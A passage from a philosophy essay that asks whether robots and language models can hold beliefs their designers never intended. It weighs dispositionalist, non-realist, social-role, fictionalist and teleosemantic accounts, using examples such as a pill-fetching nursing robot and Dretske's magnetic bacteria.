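According to Schwitzgebel, anyone who robustly has the right dispositions has the belief. "It does not matter what their causal history is", he writes, or even whether they have one. A designer's intentions are part of a robot's causal history, so they cannot matter in themselves either. A robot can therefore have beliefs it was not designed to have, because a disposition counts equally whether engineers planned it, it emerged in training or it arose by accident.

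So the robot that lightning assembled in a scrapyard could have beliefs from its first moment if it had the right dispositions. Schwitzgebel allows one exception, since some dispositions may themselves require a history. On some theories, what a person's words mean, or even what their experiences are like, depends partly on their past or surroundings. If such a theory is correct, a newly formed robot that made the sound "water" might not be disposed to say anything about water.

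His earlier paper applies this to Twin Earth. In its example, Wayne lives on Earth and his exact duplicate Dwayne lives on Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a different liquid. They share many dispositions, but only Wayne is disposed to regard a glass of water as the same kind of stuff he drank as a child. Whether they have the same beliefs depends on which dispositions matter in the context. If both are water-treatment engineers and somebody secretly swaps them, their colleagues have no reason to worry about the work, and it seems right to say that they have the same opinions about water treatment. A manager who swapped the hallway robot with its twin in the building with the solvent leak could likewise say that both robots believed the same things about the floor. For other purposes, one could say that only the first robot had any beliefs about water.

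### A sentence that nothing reads

Engineers cannot give a robot a belief just by designing it to have one. Suppose they write in a file called "beliefs" that the lobby floor cannot bear heavy loads, but because of a programming error, the robot never reads the file. It hauls a safe across the lobby without slowing down, and when someone asks about the floor, it has no answer. The robot does not believe the sentence in the file, although its engineers designed it to. Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) sums up this point with the slogan "representation is not belief".

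Most representationalists would agree about this robot, since they require a stored sentence to play the right role. But they consider the sentence a necessary part of the belief, whereas dispositionalists do not. If the robot avoided the lobby when carrying heavy loads, warned other robots about the floor and planned its routes accordingly, a dispositionalist would say it had the belief whether or not engineers could find the sentence inside it. Dispositionalists can accept that stored representations explain the behaviour of many believers, but they deny that these representations are what makes them believers.

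The programming error does not excuse the robot's behaviour as paralysis would. A paralysed person who believes that it is raining cannot fetch an umbrella, but can still draw conclusions from the rain and feel annoyed about it. The robot has no comparable dispositions. One could object that the robot would avoid the lobby if someone fixed the error, just as the paralysed person would fetch an umbrella if they recovered, but fixing the error would give the robot the belief for the first time. The case would be less clear if the error affected only the robot's steering, and the robot still warned other robots about the floor while taking a safe across it.

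### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief involves conscious experience, and he expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any machine is conscious. Meanwhile, they will still want to talk about what machines think and know. For this purpose he defines belief*, which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. It requires only the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that one can describe through networks of behavioural ones. A language model believes* that P if:

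- it consistently says P, or something to the same effect, when asked directly
- it often says so when P is relevant to something else it is writing
- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes Q or enters a state that makes it easier to write Q later
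- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel says that one could refine or add to these conditions, and that their vagueness is an advantage. None of the conditions is about what the model's makers intended.

He also imagines a robot that helps nurses and normally knows which drawer a client's pills are in. While the robot is away, somebody moves the pills. At pill time it goes to the same drawer, and the natural explanation is that it thinks the pills are still there. This is a version of a test psychologists use to find out whether children understand that people can have false beliefs.

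Rolling to a drawer is not much evidence by itself, since a timer could produce the same movement. But the robot also meets the conditions for belief*, if we extend them from words to actions. It tells anyone who asks that the pills are in the drawer. It relies on this when answering other questions, for example when it estimates that the round will take two minutes because it will not have to search. If a nurse says she is sending the drawer away for repair, it points out that the pills will go with it. When it opens the drawer and finds nothing, it says, in Schwitzgebel's example, "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?" It then starts a search or calls for help instead of holding out an empty hand to the client.

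How the robot responds to the empty drawer bears on the stability condition. The empty drawer is new evidence, so the robot should stop saying that the pills are there and look elsewhere tomorrow. If it goes back to the same drawer every day for a month, it has something closer to a habit than a belief.

The engineers may have given this robot a memory for the locations of objects, in which case its mistake is an ordinary error in a part built to hold such information. Or they may have trained a network to deliver pills on time and never found anything in it that records where things are. If the robot behaves the same way in this second case, it believes* the same thing, but the belief* is undesigned.

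In March 2025, Schwitzgebel assessed whether two language models had beliefs*. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. On 11 March he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that the models did not generally meet his conditions and probably had no beliefs* on these two subjects. They did much better on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and he thought this was probably enough for belief*. The trials were informal, the models' makers have since replaced both, and he noted at the time that the situation was changing fast.

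### In-between beliefs

Someone can match part of a stereotype and not the rest. In Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will need another route, but the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel holds that Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed, and that once we have described what Ben is disposed to do, say and feel, there is nothing further to find out.

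This differs from being unsure, such as being 60 per cent confident that the bridge is closed. Ben would be certain that it is closed if someone asked him over dinner, but at the wheel he drives as if it were open.

The chess program that brings its queen out early may be an in-between case too. Schwitzgebel describes a driver who knows exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but could not put this into words. She matches the stereotype in one narrow area of skill and hardly at all elsewhere. The program likewise moves its queen as though early queen moves were good, but if it is like Habit, it does not expect them from its opponents or give them up after defeats. Someone preparing to play against it could reasonably say that it thinks it should get its queen out early, but the same remark would mislead someone who wanted to know whether it could learn from its mistakes. A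 dispositionalist can accept both points without deciding between Dennett and Fodor.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, lists in-between cases among the main problems for representationalism, since it is hard to see how a representation could be half stored. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that a representation can be fully stored and still be hard to access. When someone slowly forgets that an old friend is called Konstantin, the name may remain in memory long after they can pick it out only from a list. Other people have conflicting beliefs that take effect in different settings, like a man who is a theist in church and an atheist in the seminar room. Ben may fail to access his belief about the closure when half asleep, and act on an older belief or out of habit instead. Moore and Botterill think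 dispositionalists lump these cases together by saying only that each person partly matches a stereotype.

An engineer would want to know which explanation was correct. If a delivery robot acknowledges that a lift is out of order and then drives to it anyway, the engineer might need to connect the message to the navigation system or delete an old map. But a dispositionalist can use these explanations too, and the cases usually also differ on the surface. A prompt helps someone remember Konstantin's name, but reminding the seminar-room atheist about church might not change his mind. Schwitzgebel can also say that we learn little about the man from "he believes both" until we know when he acts on each belief, and that this is just a description of his dispositions. Moore and Botterill accept that what someone really believes can be indeterminate, so the two sides differ less about the verdict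 on Ben than about what would explain it.

Moore and Botterill's second argument, which develops Chisholm's, is that a belief is information, and information does not incline anyone to do anything in particular until it combines with other mental states. Socrates believed that there was enough hemlock in the cup to kill him, and he drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. might leap out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep, and most people who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena will never do anything about it. The belief that there is beer in the fridge has a stereotype only because so many people like beer, whereas a hot temper has a characteristic way of showing itself. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's approach to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport.

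Schwitzgebel can reply that he never meant a stereotype to be a short list of typical actions. He says that people can work out new dispositions as they need them. Someone who hates plaid dungarees might wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor, and that disposition is part of believing that they are hideous. On this reading, the 6.30 belief includes the dispositions to get up if there is a train to catch and to stay in bed if there isn't. Dispositionalists could instead follow Owens (2014) in moving from stereotypes to dispositional profiles.

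Moore and Botterill could still ask how anyone works out the new dispositions. Presumably, we start with the content of the belief and ask what it would make sense to do if it were true, which suggests that the dispositions follow from the content. I think this is the strongest part of their case, but it does not show that the content must be stored somewhere. The nursing robot might fetch pills from the drawer, refuse to let anyone throw the drawer away, and lock it when a thief comes in. These actions all make sense if the pills are in the drawer. Whether one inner state causes them all depends on how the robot is built, and a dispositionalist can leave that question to the engineers.

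### Whether a believer has to be conscious

Schwitzgebel includes consciousness mainly because people care about it when they ask what someone believes. For example, you want to know whether your friend secretly winces at your new boyfriend's dungarees. He also thinks we would hesitate to ascribe a belief to someone whose experiences did not fit it, such as a person who avoided dungarees but, on seeing them, felt only delight or merely heard a trumpet. People's intuitions probably differ about a creature that behaved normally but had no experiences at all.

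On this account, a robot without experiences can be at best an in-between believer. Even if it matched the behavioural part of the stereotype perfectly, it would lack the experiential part, which is also important. The nursing robot would then clearly believe* but be only a borderline case of believing. Others go further and explain belief entirely in terms of experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel conviction about it or be disposed to. On that view, an unconscious robot would have no beliefs.

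A purely behavioural dispositionalist would say that the nursing robot believes, without qualification, that the pills are in the drawer. Such dispositionalists may still disagree about language models. A system that only produces text can never have beliefs if belief requires dispositions to move and act in the world we share, but it might have them if dispositions to use language are enough.

The behavioural view has more trouble with Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary creatures that have thoughts and wishes about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. Schwitzgebel can say that they have beliefs because of their experiences, and that their inability to act excuses their failure to do so. A behaviourist can say that a paralysed person would act if they recovered, but cannot say this of the weather watchers, who were never able to act. The behaviourist therefore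 has to deny that they have beliefs, which seems wrong if they look up and think that it is about to rain.

The behaviourist has a better case with robots. Schwitzgebel's argument for including consciousness depends on what we care about, and a nurse who asks whether the robot knows where the pills are probably isn't wondering what it feels like to be the robot. It is also strange to count a robot's experiences among the readily observed facts about it when nobody knows how to tell whether it has any. Schwitzgebel himself has no strong objection to a behavioural version of superficialism on pragmatic grounds, and says that insisting on consciousness may soon seem old-fashioned and "not superficial enough".

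He also expects people to drop the asterisk in practice because it is awkward to say aloud. If robots become common enough, people will say that robots believe things, at first loosely and then literally, until asking whether they really believe sounds like a philosopher's quibble. The word "belief" would then have changed meaning, and anyone asking whether robots have experiences would need a different word.

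## Non-realism and fictionalism: true belief talk without robust beliefs

Even if people come to say literally that robots believe things, the robots may not have beliefs in any robust sense. Some philosophers think the same is true of humans. Among them, minimal non-realists still count many belief reports as true, while fictionalists treat them as a sort of make-believe. On either view, a robot can fairly easily have, or count as having, a belief that nobody designed.

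### Existing without being real

In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko answers the critics of his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). His claim that beliefs exist without being real is less paradoxical than it sounds, because he requires very little for something to exist. A word's application criteria are the conditions under which competent speakers apply it, and if something meets them, things of that kind exist. The criteria for "belief" are superficial. A commuter who leaves an hour early, looks up bus times and complains about the strike meets the criteria for believing that the trains aren't running. It is therefore true that she believes this, and at least one belief exists.

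For reality, Posłajko uses a distinction that David Lewis drew between natural and non-natural properties. Any collection of things, however arbitrary, has some property in common, such as being either a teaspoon or a volcano. Only a few properties are natural, and some are more natural than others, with those of fundamental physics at the top. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, sets out what a property needs, on this view, to be natural enough to count as real:

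- Things that have it are objectively similar to one another.
- It plays a part in causal explanations.
- More fundamental properties can explain it, at least loosely.

For belief, the last requirement means explaining, in terms that natural science could accept, how a state can have content.

Posłajko thinks that belief probably fails all three tests. For the similarity test, suppose a hotel porter and a delivery robot both believe that the lift is out of order. The porter has seen the notice, dreads carrying the luggage and will apologise to guests. The robot has received a fault code and changed its route. Knowing that they share the belief tells us hardly anything about what else they have in common.

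Another critic, Amir Horowitz, complained that belief was bound to fail the test, because the test seems to require a common inner essence and nearly everyone thinks that belief is a functional property. Posłajko answers with two functional properties, one that fails the test and one that passes. There are many types of valve, and once we have said what a valve does, we can add nothing of substance about valves in general. Predators are also defined by what they do, which is hunt other animals, but they apparently share many further properties. For example, they tend to be scarcer than their prey. Philosophers call a category projectible if it supports surprising generalisations like this one. Posłajko thinks that the people who believe a given proposition are more like valves. So if a functionalist proved that the hallway robot's state H plays the role of a belief about the floor, Posłajko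 could agree that the robot has the belief and still deny that the belief is real.

His doubt about causes concerns content. As Zawidzki summarises the argument in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, the inner state that produces a piece of behaviour is neutral between several beliefs with different contents. For example, H would send the hallway robot through the kitchen whichever of its possible contents it had.

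Piotr Kozak objects that people sometimes reason better because they have come to accept a rule of logic, which seems impossible if beliefs cause nothing. Posłajko replies that people pick up habits of reasoning, and that criticism from others then changes these habits, without their intending either. He admits that this may be a serious drawback of his view. The reply is easier to accept for machines, since engineers can retrain a robot to draw better conclusions without giving it any opinions about logic.

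Posłajko's case rests mostly on a lack of evidence for realism. Psychologists don't agree on how to detect beliefs, and they use the word for several different things. He grants that surprising generalisations about believers could still turn up. Zawidzki thinks we already have them. He argues that a detective tricks a suspect into giving himself away by keeping track of what the suspect believes, and that it would be odd for people to have kept using a category that predicted nothing. Posłajko answers that people may anticipate one another through processes that underlie their talk of beliefs, so that the talk itself adds little. This answer is less convincing for machines, since attributing a belief to the rival chess program helped predict its openings, and a talent for reading faces would not have helped. Still, a useful prediction about one program is far from a generalisation about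 everything that shares its belief.

Posłajko compares beliefs to heads of state to show how a category can be useful without being natural. Many people are heads of state, and diplomats need to know who they are. But some are close to dictators and others mainly perform ceremonies, and nobody expects to find interesting laws about all of them. On his scale, money is more real than heads of state, assuming there are non-trivial generalisations about it, and a random collection of objects is less real.

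Posłajko also thinks ordinary people make a mistake about belief. When they see the commuter looking up bus times, they infer that a state stored inside her is making her do it. Several critics doubt that ordinary people have any such theory, and Annemarie Kalis points to cultures in which explanations of action don't seem to rely on inner causes. Posłajko would like people to keep attributing beliefs but drop the causal claim, using the attributions only to show how an action was justified in light of the person's reasons. Engineers would lose something, because McCarthy's way of tracing faults treats a false belief as a clue to a fault's cause.

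### How much of "the robot believes P" is a decision

Schwitzgebel asked Posłajko a question that the book had left underdeveloped. If beliefs have no hidden essence, we seem to have no grounds for denying them to a robot that behaves like a believer. Posłajko thinks this conclusion too hasty. He wants to be able to say that some systems only seem to have beliefs. He cites Dennett, who long defended machine belief but, on Posłajko's reading, dismissed language models as "counterfeit people" in 2023.

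Since Posłajko can't appeal to brain tissue or inner representations, he has to find the difference in the robot's dispositions. He imagines a robot that is "basically a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its apparent beliefs to steer itself towards goals that somebody has set. He thinks Schwitzgebel might have to count it as a believer if its answers were consistent enough. Posłajko himself would hesitate, because he thinks a believer has to plan independently, and nothing the robot does suggests plans or motives of its own.

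He calls this proposal preliminary. He also argues that a person's belief that the sea is cold involves very little beyond saying so, or nodding at the right moments, because some people who believe it stay out of the water and others plunge in. The two claims are consistent if a creature needs a rich set of dispositions to have any beliefs at all, and only a few more to have this particular one. Otherwise, it seems unfair to ask so much more of a robot than of a person.

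It is also unclear what would make a robot's plans independent. A superficialist can't appeal to the robot's history, such as whether its engineers gave it its goals. Independence would have to depend on what the robot is disposed to do now, for instance whether it sometimes turns down a job or keeps up a project that nobody asked for. Engineers could build such a robot on purpose. The nursing robot would probably not qualify, however well it keeps track of the pills.

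Posłajko adds that we should ask whether we ought to call robots believers as well as whether we can, and that the answer may depend on our social and moral aims. Saying "The robot believes that P" is then partly a decision about how to use the word "believes". A nurse and an engineer could agree on everything the nursing robot would do and say about the pills but disagree about whether it believes the pills are in the drawer, and there may be nothing left for them to find out. Similarly, Australians who agree on what the monarch and the governor-general do have argued about which of them is the head of state.

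People would still have to discover, rather than decide, that the robot would look in the drawer, or that it would search elsewhere if it found the drawer empty. And once they have settled on criteria for applying the word "belief" to robots, it is a matter of fact whether a particular robot meets them, perhaps in a way its engineers never expected. So people could decide that robots of a certain sort are capable of belief, and then discover that one of them believes something nobody designed it to believe.

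### Believing as a social role

Zawidzki and Curry accept much of this picture but think that social practices can make beliefs real. Money depends on what people think of it but still supports economic predictions.

Zawidzki relies on the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of a natural kind as a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism maintains them. The mechanism can be outside the believer. One candidate, from Dennett, is natural selection, which tends to produce well-designed creatures, and this makes the intentional stance work on them. For a chess program, the mechanism is the programmers' work. This explains why it is generally useful to treat the program as rational, but it doesn't explain why the program brings its queen out early, which is a flaw in their work.

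The other candidate is a social account that Zawidzki bases on the work of Robert Brandom. On this account, to believe something is to have a commitment that other people recognise. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is committed to Columbus's being south of Cleveland. Believers become predictable because people expect one another to live up to such commitments and complain when they don't. Zawidzki compares being a believer that P to being a mother, another role that depends on a community's attitudes about what people may and must do.

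These norms become apparent when someone acts inconsistently with a belief. If a friend tells you that a team will lose and then bets on it to win, you needn't conclude that you were wrong about what she believes. You can ask her to explain herself, or to bet differently. A doctor who suspects Covid and then sees a negative test has no similar option, because norms of consistency don't apply to a virus.

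Curry looks instead to the people who attribute beliefs. Suppose Alicja says that Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. In his view, what Jan and Lena have in common is that they both fit Alicja's model of someone who thinks this. The model helps her predict how they will bet on Sunday's match. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, had already compared belief to colour and to being nutritious. Wood is nutritious for termites but not for humans, so whether something is nutritious depends on what might eat it. Similarly, he argued, there would be no believers without creatures that attribute beliefs. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, adds that without attributors, dispositionalists have no principled way to tell one belief from another unless they appeal to deeper states.

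Posłajko objects that Curry conflates being truly attributable with being projectible. Many people are heads of state, but we can infer little else about them from that. He agrees with Zawidzki that being a believer that P is a social role, but thinks it is a thin one, because we tolerate so much odd behaviour from believers. Neither side has much data. Posłajko admits he has no conclusive proof, and the predictions Zawidzki and Curry describe are mostly everyday examples.

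### A robot that nobody holds to anything

Suppose a robot works alone in an automated depot. It keeps track of thousands of parcels. Though nobody intended it, the robot has also learned to stack parcels from a certain supplier where they can't leak on the rest. Nobody talks to it or complains about its mistakes. On Zawidzki's social account, a creature has the commitments that others take it to have. Taken strictly, the account implies that this robot has no beliefs, because nobody takes it to have any commitments. That includes beliefs about where parcels are, which its engineers built it to track, as well as beliefs about the leaks.

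There are ways to soften this result. Perhaps a robot keeps its beliefs if people once held it to its word, just as a mother alone on an island is still a mother. Or it could be enough that people would hold it to its word if they met it, although the account would then depend mostly on the robot's own dispositions and come close to dispositionalism. Several robots could also hold one another to account, for example by asking one that made a false report to explain it and relying on that robot less until it did. Zawidzki thinks that any population that coordinates through language will develop such norms, and his reasons don't seem to require that its members be human.

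Holding a robot to norms isn't enough if the robot never responds. Swearing at a printer, for example, doesn't make it more reliable. On Zawidzki's account, believers are predictable because the community's attitudes have shaped them. A chatbot may come closer if people have trained it by marking down its contradictions, though marking down an answer may not amount to holding anyone responsible for it.

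Once a robot occupies the role, it can easily acquire undesigned beliefs. Suppose the nursing robot says that the pills are in the drawer, and a nurse replies that a porter has just taken the drawer to the third floor. The robot is now committed to the claim that the pills are on the third floor, and the nurse can fairly complain if it denies this, even if no engineer thought of the possibility. But commitments go far beyond what people would normally call beliefs. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all their consequences, including some that nobody will ever prove. Zawidzki can limit this by counting only commitments on which people agree well enough to coordinate.

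Curry's comparison is more favorable to the robot in the depot. Wood in a forest without termites is still something termites could eat. If being a believer likewise depends on what someone could interpret, the robot may qualify, because a visitor could interpret it. This extends Curry's view, since he was writing about organisms. On the extended view, the robot could have undesigned beliefs as long as people somewhere had a suitable model of them.

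### Make-believe with machines

Unlike Posłajko, fictionalists don't take belief talk to be literally true. Adam Toon defends fictionalism about the human mind in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He argues that we talk as if people had representations inside their heads, much as they might have notes in their pockets, and that this helps us make sense of what they do.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) applies the idea to machines. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory holds that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning, but he points out that people clearly learn things from chatbots. To explain this, he uses Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object whose real features determine what participants should imagine. If the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger going in, regardless of what the banana's grower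 intended.

A game of make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, Mallory thinks that people imagine a pocket calculator is answering their questions, and that they learn from it because its display reliably matches the right answers. If somebody reports that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, says the film is on at eight, the report is false outside the game but still conveys when the film starts.

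Joseph Weizenbaum wrote an early chatbot, ELIZA, which played a therapist called DOCTOR. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as signs of delusion. Mallory argues that if she had really thought DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night, and would have noticed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life. More likely, she was playing along and wanted some privacy. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, but thinks it implausible that most are.

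However, a nurse who says that the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer may mean it literally but mean very little by it, in which case she is neither deluded nor pretending. If people use "thinks" loosely enough, what she says may be true. Mallory gives good reasons to think that people can talk to machines without being confused, but weaker reasons to think that they are imagining anything.

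Fictionalists can still distinguish apt attributions from inapt ones, because the prop limits what the players should imagine. Mallory mainly discusses what a chatbot's words mean, but the point also applies to beliefs. The nursing robot's answers and its trips to the drawer make it apt to say that it thinks the pills are there. It would be inapt to say that it thinks they are in the fridge or secretly despises the night staff, since nothing it does calls for imagining either. An attribution can be apt even if the robot is wrong about the pills, so a nurse who wants to rely on the robot also needs to know how reliable it is.

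A robot's designers matter no more to the game of make-believe than the farmer who grew a banana used as a prop. The chess program's habits make it appropriate to say that it thinks it should get its queen out early, and the robot that lightning assembled in a scrapyard is as good a prop as one from a factory. But these undesigned beliefs, like any the designers intended, exist only in the game. Mallory limits his account to the chatbots that existed in 2023 and allows that future systems might have intentions of their own.

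### Whether attributions become arbitrary

Even if no natural category lies behind belief talk, it does not follow that people can attribute whatever beliefs they like, because an unnatural category can still have clear rules. Calling a plumber a head of state does not make him one, and saying that the nursing robot thinks the pills are in the fridge does not make that true, or apt.

The objection has more force against the choice of rules. A calculator that shows 0.7734 gives a number in one game and, upside down, the word "hello" in another. Similarly, one hospital might count its robots as believers if they keep track of where things are, while another also requires them to have plans of their own. Staff at the two hospitals could describe identical robots differently without either being wrong. Posłajko would answer that they should choose the usage that best serves their aims. For example,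 the stricter usage might be safer if nurses tend to hear "the robot believes it" as a reason not to check the drawer themselves. People can therefore give reasons for preferring one usage, even though no test on the robots would settle the choice.

### Whether attributors need beliefs of their own

People seem to need beliefs to engage in make-believe. Mallory distinguishes pretence from delusion by a person's other attitudes, such as whether the secretary also believed that she had met a new form of life. This is not a problem for him, because he is a fictionalist about chatbots, not people. It is more serious for a fictionalist about human minds. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski report Posłajko's charge that such a view threatens to refute itself, as eliminativism does, because telling fact from fiction seems to require taking different attitudes to each.

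A fictionalist could reply that pretence shows in what people do. A child who plays that the floor is lava jumps from chair to chair, then walks across the carpet when dinner is ready. But a dispositionalist would say that the child's belief that the floor is safe consists in this pattern of behaviour, so the reply may commit the fictionalist to the existence of beliefs.

Curry explains one person's beliefs partly through another person's interpretation, but the interpreter presumably has beliefs too. He can answer by distinguishing, as he does in his paper on colours, the beliefs that people attribute in everyday life from the cognitive states that psychologists look for in the brain. Alicja needs a working model of Jan and Lena, but the model can work without anyone interpreting her. This answer would fail if her cognitive states also depended on an interpreter, a more radical idea that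 Curry considers at the end of that paper. Zawidzki's account would be circular if holding people to norms required beliefs about what they ought to do. He suggests understanding this practice through what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment.

Posłajko has the easiest answer. He can say that he believes in minimal non-realism, and on his own account this may be true. He also thinks a belief can exist without anyone attributing it, just as a boulder can exist without anyone describing it. On this view, if everyone vanished tomorrow, the robot in the depot would keep whatever beliefs it has now.

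## Theories that tie belief to design, selection or learning

Unlike the theories discussed so far, teleosemantics makes a robot's beliefs depend on its history, because it ties a state's content to the function that the state acquired through selection, learning or design. A teleosemanticist could say that two robots with identical circuits and dispositions but different histories differ in their beliefs, so that one believes the floor is wet and the other believes nothing.

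The best argument for accepting this surprising result is that beliefs can be false. A state can be false only if there is some way it is supposed to match the world. It is hard to find such a standard in what a system is doing now, but the system's history can supply one.

### Functions and the possibility of error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why a crude causal theory, on which a representation represents whatever causes it, cannot account for error. Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper caused your cat representation, so on this theory the representation is partly about crumpled paper, and you have made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the representation would mean "cat or crumpled paper or anything else you mistook for a cat".

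Functions can explain error because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased gland or a smoke alarm with a flat battery does. Similarly, a state with the function of carrying information about cats is in error when crumpled paper triggers it. Teleosemanticists rely only on the distinction biologists already draw between working properly and malfunctioning, and don't mean that the gland or the state has an obligation.

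The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a result of X's being there
- X is there because it does Z.

Hearts pump blood and also make thumping sounds, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Wright's conditions for having a function are too broad, though. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip conducts the current and continues because it does, but conducting current is not the grip's function. Most teleosemanticists therefore require functions to come from a process of selection. Roughly, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that led to their being selected. Some count only recent selection, so on their view a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight.

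The process can be something other than evolution. David Papineau appeals to learning and Dretske to conditioning, while Ruth Millikan also allows for selection among ideas that spread through a culture. But if the theory is meant to explain how content arises in the first place, the process can't rely on anyone's thoughts.

### What a bacterium's magnets represent

Dretske based his version on indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. A doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels started to ring them too, the sound would no longer indicate visitors. Because indication requires a probability of 1, a state can't indicate something falsely. Dretske proposed that R represents C if R has the function of indicating C, and that R gets this function when evolution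 or learning recruits it to guide movement because it indicates C. After that, R can misrepresent by occurring without C.

In 1986 Dretske tested this idea on bacteria that use tiny magnets to swim down towards water with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Dretske saw that whether this is a natural case of false representation depends on how one describes the function of the bacteria's magnets. If it is to indicate oxygen-free water, the bacteria have been misled, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets worked correctly and the bacteria were unlucky. Evolution gives no obvious reason to prefer either description, because the magnets indicated the safe water by indicating the field.

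Millikan looks instead at the consumer of a representation, the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Taking cover has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if a falling branch startled the beaver that made it. Likewise, swimming where the magnets point has helped bacteria only when it led them away from oxygen. On this approach, the magnets represent oxygen-free water and the bar magnet makes them misrepresent it.

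The hallway robot's state H would then mean whatever had to be true for its effects to be useful while the robot was learning. The detours kept the robot from getting stuck because the hallway was slippery, which suggests that H means only that the hallway is slippery. But if the robot also kept H because postponing the job worked, the postponement is again evidence that H is about water.

Dretske's own solution was to require learning. If a bacterium could also detect safe water by its dimness, one could still say that its inner state represented "magnetic north or dim light" rather than safe water. But if a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, the list of signs is never complete, and Dretske thought this allowed its state to represent the thing itself. A robot that entered H after wheel slip, and later learned to enter it on hearing of a burst pipe, would be such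 a creature. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies. The learning requirement also seems to rule out content in senses that animals have from birth. Dretske later dropped it as a condition on having content at all, but kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

### Meaning on loan

The rival company's robot has a dedicated wet-floor detector. The detector has a function, so it can malfunction, and its signal can be false. But it has that function because engineers wanted to know about wet floors, and their desire already had content. A theory of where content comes from must also explain the content of that desire. If the detector's function has no other source, its intentionality is derived, like that of words on a page.

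Searle gave this idea its best-known form. He contrasted a person's thirst, which is about drinking regardless of what anyone else thinks, with the French sentence "J'ai soif", which is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. He thought a computer's symbols, like the sentence, have meaning only because people give it to them. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would find sensible. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, and he argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more. He thought connecting cameras to the room would not help, because they would only deliver more symbols.

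Dretske agreed with Searle about existing computers but not about every possible machine. He told Dennett that one could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, although the artefact could not have it when first built. Whatever the engineers provided for in advance would have only the functions they assigned, but states that the machine developed in response to its surroundings could have functions of their own.

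On Dretske's view, the belief that nobody designed is more plausibly the robot's own, contrary to the usual suspicion about undesigned beliefs. The rival robot's signal that the floor is wet gets its meaning from the engineers, whereas the hallway robot's learned state H could mean something in its own right.

### The argument from programming

According to an older argument, a robot can't have any mental states of its own because it does only what its programmers made it do. Paul Ziff made this argument in *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), mainly about feelings such as tiredness. He argued that because we can program a robot to act in any way we like, we could make one that looked exhausted after lifting a feather and fresh after lifting a ton. From its behaviour we would then learn about its programmers rather than about the robot. He also thought that a robot, like a gramophone record,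 couldn't mean what it said.

J. J. C. Smart replied in the same year. He suggested that if the story in Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts, but nobody would conclude that they had no feelings. He also pointed out that a machine could learn, so its behaviour would depend on its experience as well as its original program. Hilary Putnam similarly replied in 1964 that a robot that learns can come to do things its programmers never foresaw. He added that surgeons might one day make a person act differently by operating on the brain, just as we could reprogram a robot, and that this would not show that the person had never felt anything.

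The comparison with a record is weakest for undesigned beliefs, because a record can't play a tune that nobody recorded. When the hallway robot reports a wet floor on a Tuesday night, no programmer has an opinion about that floor for it to play back. The programmers did write the learning program, but parents and teachers also shape how a child learns, and the child's later opinions are not theirs. Ziff's example of the feather and the ton shows that someone could build a robot to give a false impression of its states, so one performance is poor evidence, but it doesn't show that a robot with stable dispositions that nobody scripted lacks the states those dispositions suggest.

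### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett attacked the distinction between original and derived intentionality in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). The essay grew out of a discussion with Fodor, in which Dennett proposed starting with a simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless metal disc). Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett thought that people, too, have only derived intentionality.

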